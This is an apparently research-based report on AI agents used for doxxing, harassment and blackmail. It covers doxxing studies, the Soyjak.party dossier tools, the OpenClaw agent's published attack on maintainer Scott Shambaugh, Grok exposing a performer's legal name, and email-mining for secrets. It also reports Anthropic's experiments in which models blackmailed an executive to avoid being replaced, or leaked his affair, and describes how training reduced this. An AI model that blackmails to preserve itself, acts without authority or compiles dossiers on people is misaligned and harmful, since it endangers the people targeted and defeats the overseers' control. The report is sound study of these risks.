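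For someone like Marta, a refusal could be dangerous. If the running club's results show where she is every Tuesday evening, she needs to find out before her former partner does. People who are being stalked may also ask about a stalker's methods. Harrison Dupré acknowledges this, but argues that public guides already explain the tactics to victims and that the detail in Grok's answers was more useful to a stalker.

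Journalists may lose less from a single refusal because they can do the search themselves, but they investigate many people who don't want to be investigated. An assistant that refuses to connect a named person with a company or a court case protects fraudsters along with everyone else. Exempting public figures helps only partly, because the director of a shell company may have no public profile until the story appears.

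Public opinion doesn't give developers a clear rule either. When Chen and colleagues asked 60 people whether investigating someone's public information violates privacy, the answers ranged from no invasion to a severe one. Paleka and colleagues asked their volunteers whether assistants should do such work, and 44% of those who answered wanted assistants to neither usually refuse nor usually help, although they had just seen what an agent could find about them.

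Refusals restrict people who depend on consumer apps more than people who build agents, who can switch to a model that refuses less, including an open-weight one. Those who depend on apps include most people who want to check their own exposure, but also jealous former partners with no technical skill. Grok's short answers to short questions were dangerous mainly when people like these former partners used it, because they could get an address without building anything.

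## What does doxxing do to the people it targets?

Hackers in the 1990s took revenge on rivals by "dropping dox" (short for documents) that revealed their rivals' offline identities. People have now been doxxing one another for about three decades, mostly without AI, and the harm from that period is the baseline for judging what agents add.

### How common is it?

Surveys usually count doxxing together with other abuse. ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, published *Online Hate and Harassment* in 2024. For the report, the polling firm YouGov asked 2,479 American adults what had happened to them on social media, including whether someone had released their private information without permission. 22% said they had experienced severe harassment in the previous 12 months, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate was 45% among transgender respondents and 31%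 among disabled respondents.

"Severe harassment" covers doxxing, physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment, sustained harassment and swatting (making a hoax call that sends emergency services to someone's home). So at most 22% of people said someone had doxxed them that year, and the share could be much lower. The question is also broad, because a former friend who posts a private message and a stranger who posts a home address have both released private information.

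Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) reports that 27% of the 10,000 women surveyed had experienced online harassment, up 17%, or about four percentage points, from a year earlier. This figure also combines doxxing with cyberbullying, sexual harassment and AI-generated abuse. Incogni sells a service that removes people's data from the web, so it benefits from alarming results. Neither survey can show whether AI agents contributed to the increase.

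Interviews can show how doxxing does harm, though they can't show how common it is either. For *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 survivors of doxxing in mainland China, most of them students. Many of the attacks began with trivial arguments. One person said that a celebrity looked better in historical costume than in modern clothes, and a fan responded by posting the commenter's details in a fan group.

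### What a dox file contains

The best evidence about dox files themselves comes from *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame*, a 2017 paper by Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues. They collected 1.7 million text files over about 13 weeks from three sites where doxxers often posted. Their software flagged 5,530 of the files as doxes. Removing duplicates left 4,528, or roughly 350 a week. In testing, about one in five of the files the software flagged was a false alarm. The researchers then labelled 464 doxes by hand.

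| Information | Share of dox files |
|---|---|
| Postal address | 90% |
| Phone number | 61% |
| Email address | 54% |
| Details of relatives | 51% |
| Date of birth | 33% |
| Passwords | 9% |
| Credit card number | 4% |
| Criminal record | 1% |

People-search sites sell most of this information. The files mainly contained ways for hostile strangers to reach someone. They held few embarrassing secrets, unlike the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent wrote about infidelity and missing fathers.

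The targets in Snyder and colleagues' study were 82% male and 22 years old on average, and the youngest was ten. The study could count only files that somebody had published on sites popular with gamers and hackers, so it would probably miss a man hunting for his former partner, who has no reason to publish what he finds. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with Sherman's statement that violence by people who use data brokers falls mostly on women.

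Of the 464 files, 132 included a motive. In 68 of these, the doxxer claimed to be serving justice, for example because the target had allegedly cheated others on a forum. Another 52 were motivated by revenge, and only five were political. Most doxxers who explained themselves apparently thought the target deserved it. Some academics also defend certain kinds of doxxing, and Molas (2025) notes in *Doxing*, a literature review, that part of the scholarly debate is about whether doxxing is good or bad.

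Other doxxers do it for money. Larsen (2024), a security tester, describes a criminal who tried to extort his rare username from him to resell it. When that failed, the criminal published Larsen's address, phone numbers, old passwords and relatives' names. Nothing further happened, but Larsen feared for his safety. He later interviewed doxxers, including a member of a wanted gang who claimed a six-figure income from doxxing and extortion. That figure is unverified, and the gang member had reasons to exaggerate. Maras (2024) did, however, study an online shop that sells dox files and also charges for taking them down.

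### From a published address to harm

Anyone with a way to reach the target can send **threats**. One of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed described receiving funeral wreaths, joss paper (which mourners burn for the dead) and knives. A business rival published the phone number of another man's parents, who ran their own business and had to keep answering in case a customer was calling. A third survivor had suicidal thoughts and needed medication for stress-related heart symptoms.

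Some doxxers also sell violence. The abstract of Larsen's 2024 Black Hat talk, *From Doxing to Doorstep*, describes extortionists who hire people to throw bricks, set fires or shoot.

**Swatting** is falsely reporting an emergency, such as a hostage-taking, to send armed police to a target's address. The police can't easily tell the hoax from a real emergency. *The Dark Nexus Between Harm Groups and The Com* (2024) describes an extremist group that combines swatting with doxxing and extortion in campaigns against children. Snyder and colleagues proposed giving police a list of recently doxxed addresses, so that officers would know to suspect a hoax before forcing entry.

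Former partners often already know enough to make a search easy. One survivor in China had an ex-partner whose contacts could reportedly buy anybody's "entire profile, even relatives' details" for a few thousand yuan (several hundred dollars). Publicly doxxing someone also recruits strangers to do what the former partner might not dare to do alone.

**Loss of work** is sometimes the aim of doxxing. *Automated Detection of Doxing on Twitter* (2022) lists getting people fired and running them out of town among the goals of doxxers who see themselves as vigilantes. One woman told Zhan and colleagues that rumours attached to her real name had reached her clients. Several of her projects stopped, and her mentor suggested she take a break. Such evidence comes from individual accounts, so it can't show how many people lose their jobs.

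**Withdrawal from public life** is easier to measure. Snyder and colleagues monitored the social media accounts named in dox files. During the summer of 2016, 17% of 87 doxxed Instagram accounts closed or became more private, compared with 0.1% of randomly chosen accounts. Some of the random accounts were probably abandoned, which exaggerates the difference, but the difference is too large for that to be the only cause. Across all the networks, more than a third of these changes came within a day of the dox. Most of the Chinese survivors also left social media for a while or gave up the internet.

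### The Minnesota shootings

On 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, went to the homes of Minnesota legislators. He killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, and shot and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife. He pleaded guilty and received two life terms plus 40 years, according to the Associated Press's *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life* (2026).

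Police found notebooks in the suspect's car. Oremus and Jiménez (2025) report in *Suspect in Minnesota shootings listed 45 officials in notebook* that the notebooks contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name, and a list of 11 people-search sites. The Record quotes another of his notes: "Most property records in America are public."

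A list of websites doesn't prove he found the addresses there. Shortly after the attack, The Minnesota Star Tribune wrote that it was unclear whether he had used these sites or official sources. A year later, prosecutors said he had used people-search sites to find legislators' homes, according to *Boelter Pleads Guilty in Minnesota Lawmaker Killings* (2026), an article on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection.

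Even if the prosecutors are right, Boelter might have found the addresses without the sites. Some states published legislators' addresses themselves. ASIS International's *Minnesota Politicians Shot* mentions that North Dakota officials removed home addresses from legislators' biography pages within hours of the shootings. The case shows that a killer needs very little information. But Boelter spent months planning, so an agent that saved him a few evenings of searching would probably not have changed what he did.

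### When the dossier is wrong

A dossier can identify its target correctly and still do harm by making false claims about them. Zhan and colleagues found that fabricated material did damage because doxxers attached it to accurate details. In one case, doxxers used AI to put a man's face into pornographic videos and posted them with his real identity. A viewer who could confirm his name had some reason to believe the videos were real. False claims in an agent's mostly accurate dossier gain credibility in the same way.

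A dossier that lists an old address can also send people to a stranger's home. Snyder and colleagues cite a 2015 news report in which a forum user offered to swat a critic of Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games, and the police went to the critic's old address. Anyone who had since moved into such a house would have no reason to expect the police.

Doxxers made mistakes even before they had AI agents. Snyder and colleagues checked 36 files that gave both a postal address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and roughly reveals its location. In three files, the two addresses were in distant states or countries. The target may have been hiding the connection's true location, or one of the addresses may have belonged to someone else. The test also could not detect a wrong street in the right state.

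Agents could spread such errors more widely. Lermen and colleagues' agent was right about 90% of the Hacker News users it named. If a group unmasked 1,000 accounts at that precision, it would accuse about 100 people of writing something they never wrote. To prove they are someone else, those people may have to publish where they live, where they work or what other accounts they use. Doxxers who believe they are serving justice may also dismiss a denial as what a guilty person would say. Strangers who phoned the physiotherapist with Marta's name might not believe that they had the wrong woman.

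### Was information ever the bottleneck?

A sceptic can argue that few people get doxxed because few people are malicious enough to do it, and that cheaper searches won't change that. On this view, anyone who wanted an address could already get one. Snyder and colleagues found services that compiled a dox file for as little as $5 in 2017. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Continuing Threat of Doxing as an Extremist Tactic* cites a 2023 news report that sellers were offering a person's past addresses, taken from credit reports, for $15. Doxxing didn't take much skill either. One of the Chinese survivors traced his doxxer, who turned out to be a secondary school student.

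The defenders of the opposite view reply that agents remove the need for skill and time and lift the limit on how many people one attacker can investigate. The disagreement is easier to see in a simple model. Suppose someone doxxes a target when

$$b > c + r$$

where $b$ is what the attack is worth to the attacker, $c$ is the cost of the information, and $r$ is everything else that holds the attacker back, such as the risk of arrest, the effort of using the information, and conscience. Putting spite into dollars is crude, but it helps to compare the two arguments.

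If $c$ is $5, making the information free adds only attackers for whom $b$ exceeds $r$ by less than $5, and there can't be many of them. But $5 was the price of an address and a phone number, which is what the sceptic is talking about. The other side is talking mostly about full dossiers. Paleka and colleagues' volunteers estimated that a full dossier took about $2,160 of human work, and an agent writes one for about $100. This drop in cost adds everyone for whom $b$ exceeds $r$ by between $100 and $2,160. Nobody has measured how many people fall into either range, so we can't settle the dispute with this model.

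Several findings support the sceptic. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, concludes that violent extremists in the United States almost certainly need only basic details, such as a home address or phone number, to threaten or attack someone. The $5 service was a better deal for those details than an agent that costs $16 per person.

Seven of the 18 Chinese survivors also tried to dox their attackers in return, but none published anything. They mentioned legal risk and doubted that it would help. In the model, $r$ represents what stopped them. Making information easier to get would change nothing for people like these, unless it changed how quickly they could act. One said he had acted "in a moment of rage" and stopped soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues' agent needed about 20 minutes to profile a person, and some people who would calm down during a week of searching would still be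 angry after 20 minutes.

The harm of doxxing also seems to depend on what happens after publication. After Facebook and Instagram began hiding more abuse from their users, the share of doxxed accounts that closed or became more private fell from 22% to 3% on Facebook and from 17% to 6% on Instagram, although the targets' details were just as public as before. If these changes caused the drop, part of the harm depended on whether abusers could reach the target, not only on what they knew. The comparison is weak because the researchers collected the later doxxing files in a different season and from more sites.

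Zhan and colleagues describe two kinds of doxxer. Ordinary users, the more common kind, pieced together information about a target from usernames, old photos and school websites. People with technical skill or access to leaked data tended to expose more sensitive details, such as addresses, identity numbers and relatives. An agent could give ordinary users some of that skill, though not the illegal data sources. Survivors also described attackers who dug up posts from years earlier to shame them. Reading ten years of someone's posts used to take an attacker a great deal of time, but a language model can do it in minutes.

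The limit on the number of targets matters mainly to extortionists and harassment groups. For them, $r$ may also fall if agents write and send the threats too.

The sceptic's prices also apply only to people whose current address is for sale. Someone who has just moved to escape a violent man may not be in the registers yet, or may have deliberately stayed out of them. Marta's old address probably still costs a dollar or so, but her former partner would have to piece together the new one from what her bank, her running club and her sister have published. That work used to be expensive, which protected the people who had most reason to hide.

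## Where have agents been used to harass people?

People have built AI agents for doxxing and tried them on real targets, but the documented cases are few and most rest on a single source. The tools most like the agents in the research papers appeared on Soyjak.party, an imageboard where people post pictures and comments anonymously. *Big Trouble on Small Forums*, a report by the extremism-tracking group GPAHE, describes the site as rife with racism and calls for violence. Its users were running harassment campaigns, mostly against private people, before they had any AI tools.

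### Doxxing tools on an imageboard

Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe websites, published an investigation of the forum's AI tools in July 2026. Antipov reports that its researchers found users discussing at least three tools that had appeared since October 2025. The makers connected existing language models to search services and collections of breach data rather than training their own models, so a user only has to enter a name or other starting information. One maker asked the forum for bug reports and suggestions. Users tried that tool on real people, and the maker gradually added the features they wanted. In March 2026, somebody announced another tool as a fully autonomous agent that could write a complete dossier from a single request.

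The researchers found finished reports on at least four private people, but it is much less clear how good those reports are. The maker calls the tools "fully autonomous", and nobody seems to have published a test of that claim. Forum users warned one another that the language models could mix up different people and invent details. Their warnings deserve more weight than the maker's advertising because they wanted the tools to work. As Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* points out, breach data also make such errors more likely, because the records on a person may be partial or out of date.

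The same article, published in September, reports that forum users combined old fragments of data, including birthdays and family members, to identify and attack new targets. It doesn't describe any of the attacks or specify whether the users combined the data by hand. Open Measures sells monitoring to corporate security teams and recommends its own product in the article, so it benefits if the threat looks large. Antipov's account summarises the company's investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

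If the description of the tools is right, they give unskilled doxxers the leaked data that ordinary users in Zhan and colleagues' study mostly did without. But very few victims are known. The four reports are a minimum, because the researchers could see only what users chose to post. By comparison, at the rate Snyder and colleagues measured, about 350 dox files a week, doxxers would have published about 14,000 files in the roughly 40 weeks between October 2025 and the July investigation. Nothing suggests that AI tools account for more than a small part of doxxing. Researchers also found mentions of the tools on Kiwi Farms, a forum focused on harassment, and in a channel on the chat service Discord, but the mentions don't show that anyone there used them. In September, Open Measures still considered AI doxxing largely limited to Soyjak.party.

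Harassers may not need to build their own tools. 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes a website that collects a person's YouTube comments and uses AI to guess where they live and what their politics might be. The developer says the service is for police, but anyone can sign up. The article does not establish that anyone had used it to harass a commenter.

GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, makes the broader claim that extremist groups can now produce targeting dossiers within minutes instead of weeks, using breach data and AI facial recognition. Its examples are mercenaries who recruited arsonists in London and militants who compiled "kill lists". These cases show that collected information can lead to violence, but not that an agent collected it.

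### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The best-documented case is an attack on the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used set of tools for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

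In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make the software slightly faster. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source program, first released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer and acts without being prompted. Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts about the affair, that he had set the task aside for new programmers to learn on. He had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change himself.

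The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had closed the request only because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent also accused him of gatekeeping.

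To write this, the agent went through his past contributions to the project and searched for him elsewhere online. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece*, Shambaugh says it used what it found to argue that he was a hypocrite, driven by ego and fear of competition. So the agent compiled a small dossier from public material, mostly about his work. Shambaugh adds that its posts included obvious factual errors of the kind language models invent.

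The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his own account of what happened or the full discussion. This is only his impression of the comments he happened to read, but it suggests that a stranger who finds only the accusation, as an employer might, may well believe it.

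Within days, the technology site Ars Technica published further false statements in its coverage of the story, attributing several sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written or said. The site admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the agent's attack and the invented quotations as separate incidents.

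Shambaugh considers himself an unusually well-prepared target. He knew that the writer was an agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He writes in his third post that he had also removed his details from data brokers and thought carefully about what he published under his own name. On the day of the attack, he had several free hours to write a reply, which he believes has protected his reputation so far. If the target had lacked that time or knowledge, the accusation would have been online without a reply.

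### How far did the agent act alone?

About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and told Shambaugh that the project was a kind of social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix errors in such software and to blog frequently about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, often telling the agent to answer people without asking first. When the agent passed on the angry reactions to its post, the operator replied only that the agent should act more professionally, and kept it running for six days after the attack.

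The operator's denial includes a sentence that, taken literally, is an admission. The operator says they did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and did not review the post before it appeared, but between those two statements they wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". They probably left out a "not", and Shambaugh reads the passage as a denial.

No one can confirm who the operator is, either. Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, treats the statement as genuine because whoever posted it had access to the agent's GitHub account. But the agent had that access too and could have posted the statement itself. Shambaugh has a better reason to think a person wrote it. The statement contains spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes that word processors insert, while the agent's posts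 use plain apostrophes.

Shambaugh weighs three explanations and gives odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The agent attacked nobody else and published an apology, which doesn't fit a prank | The operator has a motive to play down their part, and no full activity log is public |
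| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, and waited six days to come forward | There was little reason to expect that the post would attract attention |
| A person wrote the attack, or had a chatbot write it, and posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had reported an attack of this kind before | The research and long posts came too quickly for a person working by hand |

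The strongest technical evidence is the account's GitHub activity. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This makes it very unlikely that a person was typing everything. The activity is much weaker evidence for choosing between the first two explanations, because an operator could have sent one instruction and left the agent running. That choice depends mainly on the operator's statements and on guesses about motive.

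Shambaugh also cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. That figure may be a poor guide to an account that spent its time submitting code, because people on Moltbook had an audience for pretending to be bots. If it were used as the starting point anyway, the odds that the agent acted alone would begin at 46 to 54. To reach his 75%, or odds of three to one, the remaining evidence would have to be about 3.5 times as likely if the agent acted alone as if a person was behind the attack. That is a modest requirement, and the activity record alone may meet it for the third explanation, though perhaps not for the second.

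Even if nobody ordered the attack, somebody wrote at least part of the file that shaped the agent's behaviour. OpenClaw agents read a "soul" document, which describes their character in plain English. This agent's document described it as a god of scientific programming and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not back down, champion free speech and not leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it didn't encourage the agent to harm anyone or use any of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

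The file also includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, while others resemble a language model's prose. The operator claims not to know when the line about not backing down appeared. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote a few lines, the agent added or changed others, and the resulting file made a combative reply likely.

He argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked through their websites. He reports no test of this, although it would fit the gap between consumer products and custom agents in the refusal studies. One reader, commenting under Shambaugh's second post, disputes the comparison, suggesting that an operator would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, which sounds harmless, rather than an attack. The reader also objects to treating responsibility as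 unimportant, because uncertainty about who was responsible lets people pass off deliberate harassment as a malfunction.

Shambaugh replies, in effect, that both possibilities are bad. Either a person can now order a personal attack with almost no effort, or an agent can attack somebody whom nobody wanted to hurt. The difference may matter little to the person under attack, but it matters a lot for predicting how common such attacks will become. The sceptic's argument about doxxing assumes that harassment needs a malicious person who thinks the attack is worth the trouble. If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, this attack needed only a careless person, and the number of such attacks would depend on how many poorly supervised agents are running, as well as on how many people want to harm someone.

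### A performer's legal name

Grok, the xAI chatbot that gave Futurism's journalists people's home addresses in a test, has also revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012, according to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*. She wrote to Grok on X that her legal name had become public only after the chatbot "doxxed" her. She said other AI scrapers (programs that copy material from the web) had since spread her private information across the internet.

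CyberScoop reports the disclosure as fact, but the claim that the name had been private until then comes from the performer. Some record linking her two names probably existed, since Grok had to get the legal name from somewhere. The name could still have been private in practice, which matters most. If fans had searched for about 13 years without finding it, practical obscurity had protected her until Grok gave the name in a single public answer. Anyone can now copy it from a page that states it outright.

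CyberScoop doesn't report who prompted the answer or why. It may have been a stalker, a curious fan or someone who never asked for her name. The case is therefore weak evidence that a user harassed her, though it is good evidence that a chatbot can dox someone publicly. It is also unclear whether an agent was involved, because a chatbot may produce such an answer after one search or none.

### Governments and their critics

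State-linked operations use AI both to watch critics and to attack them. *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, by Nover, describes one example of each that OpenAI reported. The first was a Chinese program for collecting social media posts critical of China as they appeared. In the second, a group used OpenAI's models to write English-language posts attacking Chinese dissidents. It also distributed Spanish translations of its messages, along with criticism of the United States, to people in Latin America.

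Neither operation compiled dossiers, according to Nover. A program that collects critical posts could provide material for them, because each post has an author, and a state that can identify the author can put pressure on them or their relatives. But Nover doesn't report that anyone took this step, or name an agency that ran either project. In the attacks on dissidents, a language model did the publishing, but it's unclear whether it also did the research.

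OpenAI can see how customers use its systems, so it is better placed than most outsiders to find such operations. Even so, it found the surveillance program largely by luck. The program ran on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, so OpenAI could not observe it. OpenAI discovered the program when the developers used OpenAI's tools to find errors in their code, and it would probably never have known about the program otherwise.

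### Why nobody has a count

A person who finds their address on a forum usually cannot tell how the doxxer found it, because an agent and a patient human may both find the same address. If Marta's former partner appeared at her running club, she could only guess whether he had used an agent, read the club's website himself or heard about it from a relative.

The known cases are therefore skewed toward those that were easy to discover. Shambaugh could tell that an agent had attacked him because the account was openly run by one. The performer saw Grok's answer because it was public; in a private chat, only the person who asked would have seen it. Researchers found the Soyjak.party tools because the makers advertised them on an open forum. A careful stalker who runs a model at home leaves none of these traces, so cases like Marta's are the least likely to come to light.

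Surveys don't provide the missing information, because victims can't report a tool they never saw. Model developers have records of what customers do on their systems, but not of what people do with downloaded models. Some operators make even the developers' records hard to interpret. For example, the agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on models from several companies in turn so that no single company could see everything it did.

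Public catalogues depend on someone publishing an account first. The AI Incident Database had six reports about the attack on Shambaugh, who writes well and had the attention of thousands of programmers. A reader commented under his fourth post that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with the reader's personal information and set them to send insults, until the reader gave up and closed entire accounts. The reader said the police weren't equipped to deal with it and the websites didn't care. Nobody has verified the story, and the bots may have been simple scripts with no language model behind them. If it is true, the harassment was worse than what Shambaugh faced, and the comment may be the only public record of it.

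On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on the social network Mastodon for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common, and wanted to know whether anyone was collecting cases. He linked to only one example, Shambaugh's, which was then nine months old.

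## Can agents find and use material for blackmail?

A blackmailer has to find something the target wants hidden, judge what the target would give to keep it hidden, and make a threat the target believes. An agent could be good at one of these and poor at the others. For example, the court notice about Marta's debt is easy to find, but a threat to show it to the bank works only if she thinks the sender would do it.

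### Finding a secret

Agents can find secrets on the open web. Dossiers on volunteers revealed an affair and a relative in a psychiatric institution. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) considers the private files on a computer that a criminal has already broken into, which are a richer source.

They argue that criminals have had to choose between attacking a few people in depth and attacking many people in the same crude way. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, takes the second approach. Some gangs also threaten to publish what they steal, but they often dump gigabytes of files without knowing what is in them, because paying someone to read each victim's messages would cost too much. A language model could read all the messages and pick out what each victim would pay most to hide.

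To test this, the researchers used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They sorted the emails by employee, gave each collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it to describe everyone that employee wrote to. In one man's emails, the model identified one woman as his wife, because they discussed groceries and errands, and another as a colleague he was having an affair with. It had to consider all his emails together to tell the two relationships apart.

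The request didn't mention blackmail or secrets, so little in it would have triggered a refusal from a model trained to refuse blackmail. Similarly, the models inside IcebergExplorer mostly failed to detect that they were profiling someone.

The experiment found one affair in 150 mailboxes, and nobody knows how many secrets the model missed. The emails have also been public since 2002, so some of them, or articles about them, may have been in the model's training data. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could find the affair reliably, and processing the whole archive with it would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per mailbox, close to the $16 it cost to match a private investigator with Paleka and colleagues' agent.

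Models also found sensitive information in photos and audio recordings. From 540 photos on one researcher's phone, models worked out the names, birth dates and addresses of family members, reconstructed trips, and found medical information on a scanned invoice. Another model processed 680 Enron recordings, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company.

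Searching public material without a target worked much less well. Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million random images from the web for private financial information. It flagged 210, but only 12 were actually sensitive. At about one cent per image, the search would cost around $10,000, or more than $800 for each sensitive image. An extortionist would do better to choose a person first and then look for their secrets.

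Agents could already do the simpler parts of the work. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) gave agents running on models from July 2024 the name of a university and had them collect the contact details of its computer science professors. Up to 95.9% of the details were correct, and with GPT-4o a task took about ten seconds and cost two cents. Universities publish these details so that people can reach their staff, so the results show that an agent can find where to send a threat, but not that it can find material to use in one.

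The same agents wrote social media posts in a professor's name endorsing a claim the attacker had chosen. Up to 93.9% of these posts were rated authentic, but a language model did the rating. The agents also wrote phishing emails, given only the recipient's email address. In a study with 60 participants, up to 47% clicked the link, a little below the 54% that Heiding and colleagues measured. An agent that can write such emails could presumably also write a threat that shows how much the sender knows about the recipient.

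### What is silence worth?

Suppose a blackmailer demands a payment of $v$. Let $D$ be the damage that exposure would do to the target, in dollars, $r$ the chance that the blackmailer publishes if the target refuses, and $k$ the chance that the blackmailer publishes even after being paid. There is also some chance, $s$, that the secret comes out through somebody else. A target who weighed this up calmly would pay only when

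$$(1-s)(r-k)D > v$$

If exposure would cost the target $20,000, $r$ is 50%, $k$ is 10%, and nobody else is likely to find the secret, the target should pay up to $8,000. If there is an even chance that somebody else will reveal it ($s$ is 50%), the limit falls to $4,000. Frightened people don't calculate like this, and many would pay more, but the formula shows that secrets taken from the open web give an extortionist less leverage because other people can find them too. As agents make searching easier, $s$ rises, so an extortionist would find more secrets but each would be worth less.

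To estimate $D$, an agent would need to know about the target's life, because $D$ depends more on that than on the secret. A debt may matter a lot to someone who works in a bank and very little to a gardener, and an affair is worth nothing to a blackmailer if the spouse already knows. The Enron experiment didn't test this kind of judgment, because the model only described relationships and the researchers decided which one a blackmailer could use.

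The best evidence that a model can help decide how much to demand comes from crimes against organisations. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to steal, analysed stolen financial records to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. The victims were real, but a person directed Claude and the material was stolen. A company's accounts also give a fair idea of what it can afford, but no comparable record shows what a person would pay to hide an affair.

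Sextortion gangs, who threaten to send sexual images of victims to people the victims know, don't have this problem. They often get the image from the victim, almost anyone would dread its release, and they can find people to send it to in the victim's list of friends on social media. An agent could compile a better list of contacts, but the victim couldn't tell that it was better.

Mistakes may also hurt a blackmailer more than they hurt other criminals. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of a criminal's attempts to break into computers fail because the model invented a flaw, the criminal loses only about 10% of the income. But someone threatened over an affair that never happened knows the accusation is false and has less to fear from going to the police, unless other people are likely to believe it.

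### Threats that nobody ordered

An agent may also blackmail someone without being asked to by its operator. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in mid-2025, describes an experiment in which models read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model later that day.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 identified the executive's affair as leverage. It listed five options with their advantages and drawbacks, and noted that a threat would leave evidence. It then sent him a threat worded so that it could be denied, which hinted at his "personal considerations" without mentioning the affair and warned that the next seven minutes would decide how things turned out.

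Anthropic then ran a text-only version 100 times on each of 16 models. In one condition, the model was told to serve American interests, while the company was moving away from that goal. In another, it had no assigned goal, and the model due to replace it would have the same priorities. The table shows how often six of the models attempted blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
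|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict, no model attempted blackmail, even though the affair was still in the emails. So finding a secret wasn't enough to make the models use it. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that find a secret while compiling a dossier for an ordinary client, at least if the client isn't obstructing them.

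The high rates also depended on a very artificial setting. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make two of its own models misbehave more often. The emails implied that honest persuasion would fail and that nobody senior was reachable. They also put the affair, the planned replacement and the person responsible close together, with little else to consider, so a model might have treated the affair as a detail it was meant to use. The rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary work.

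Some of the models revealed the affair instead of threatening to reveal it, which could hurt the executive but left no secret to blackmail him with. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to his wife in a message disguised as an automated company alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee.

Even when instructions told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it attempted blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%. In another variant, Anthropic asked the same model to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

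### Can training prevent it?

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer attempted blackmail in these tests. They think a gap in training caused the original problem. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations with a user, without tools, and it carried over poorly when a model acted as an agent. They believe that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the web, including stories in which an AI turns against people.

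Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%.

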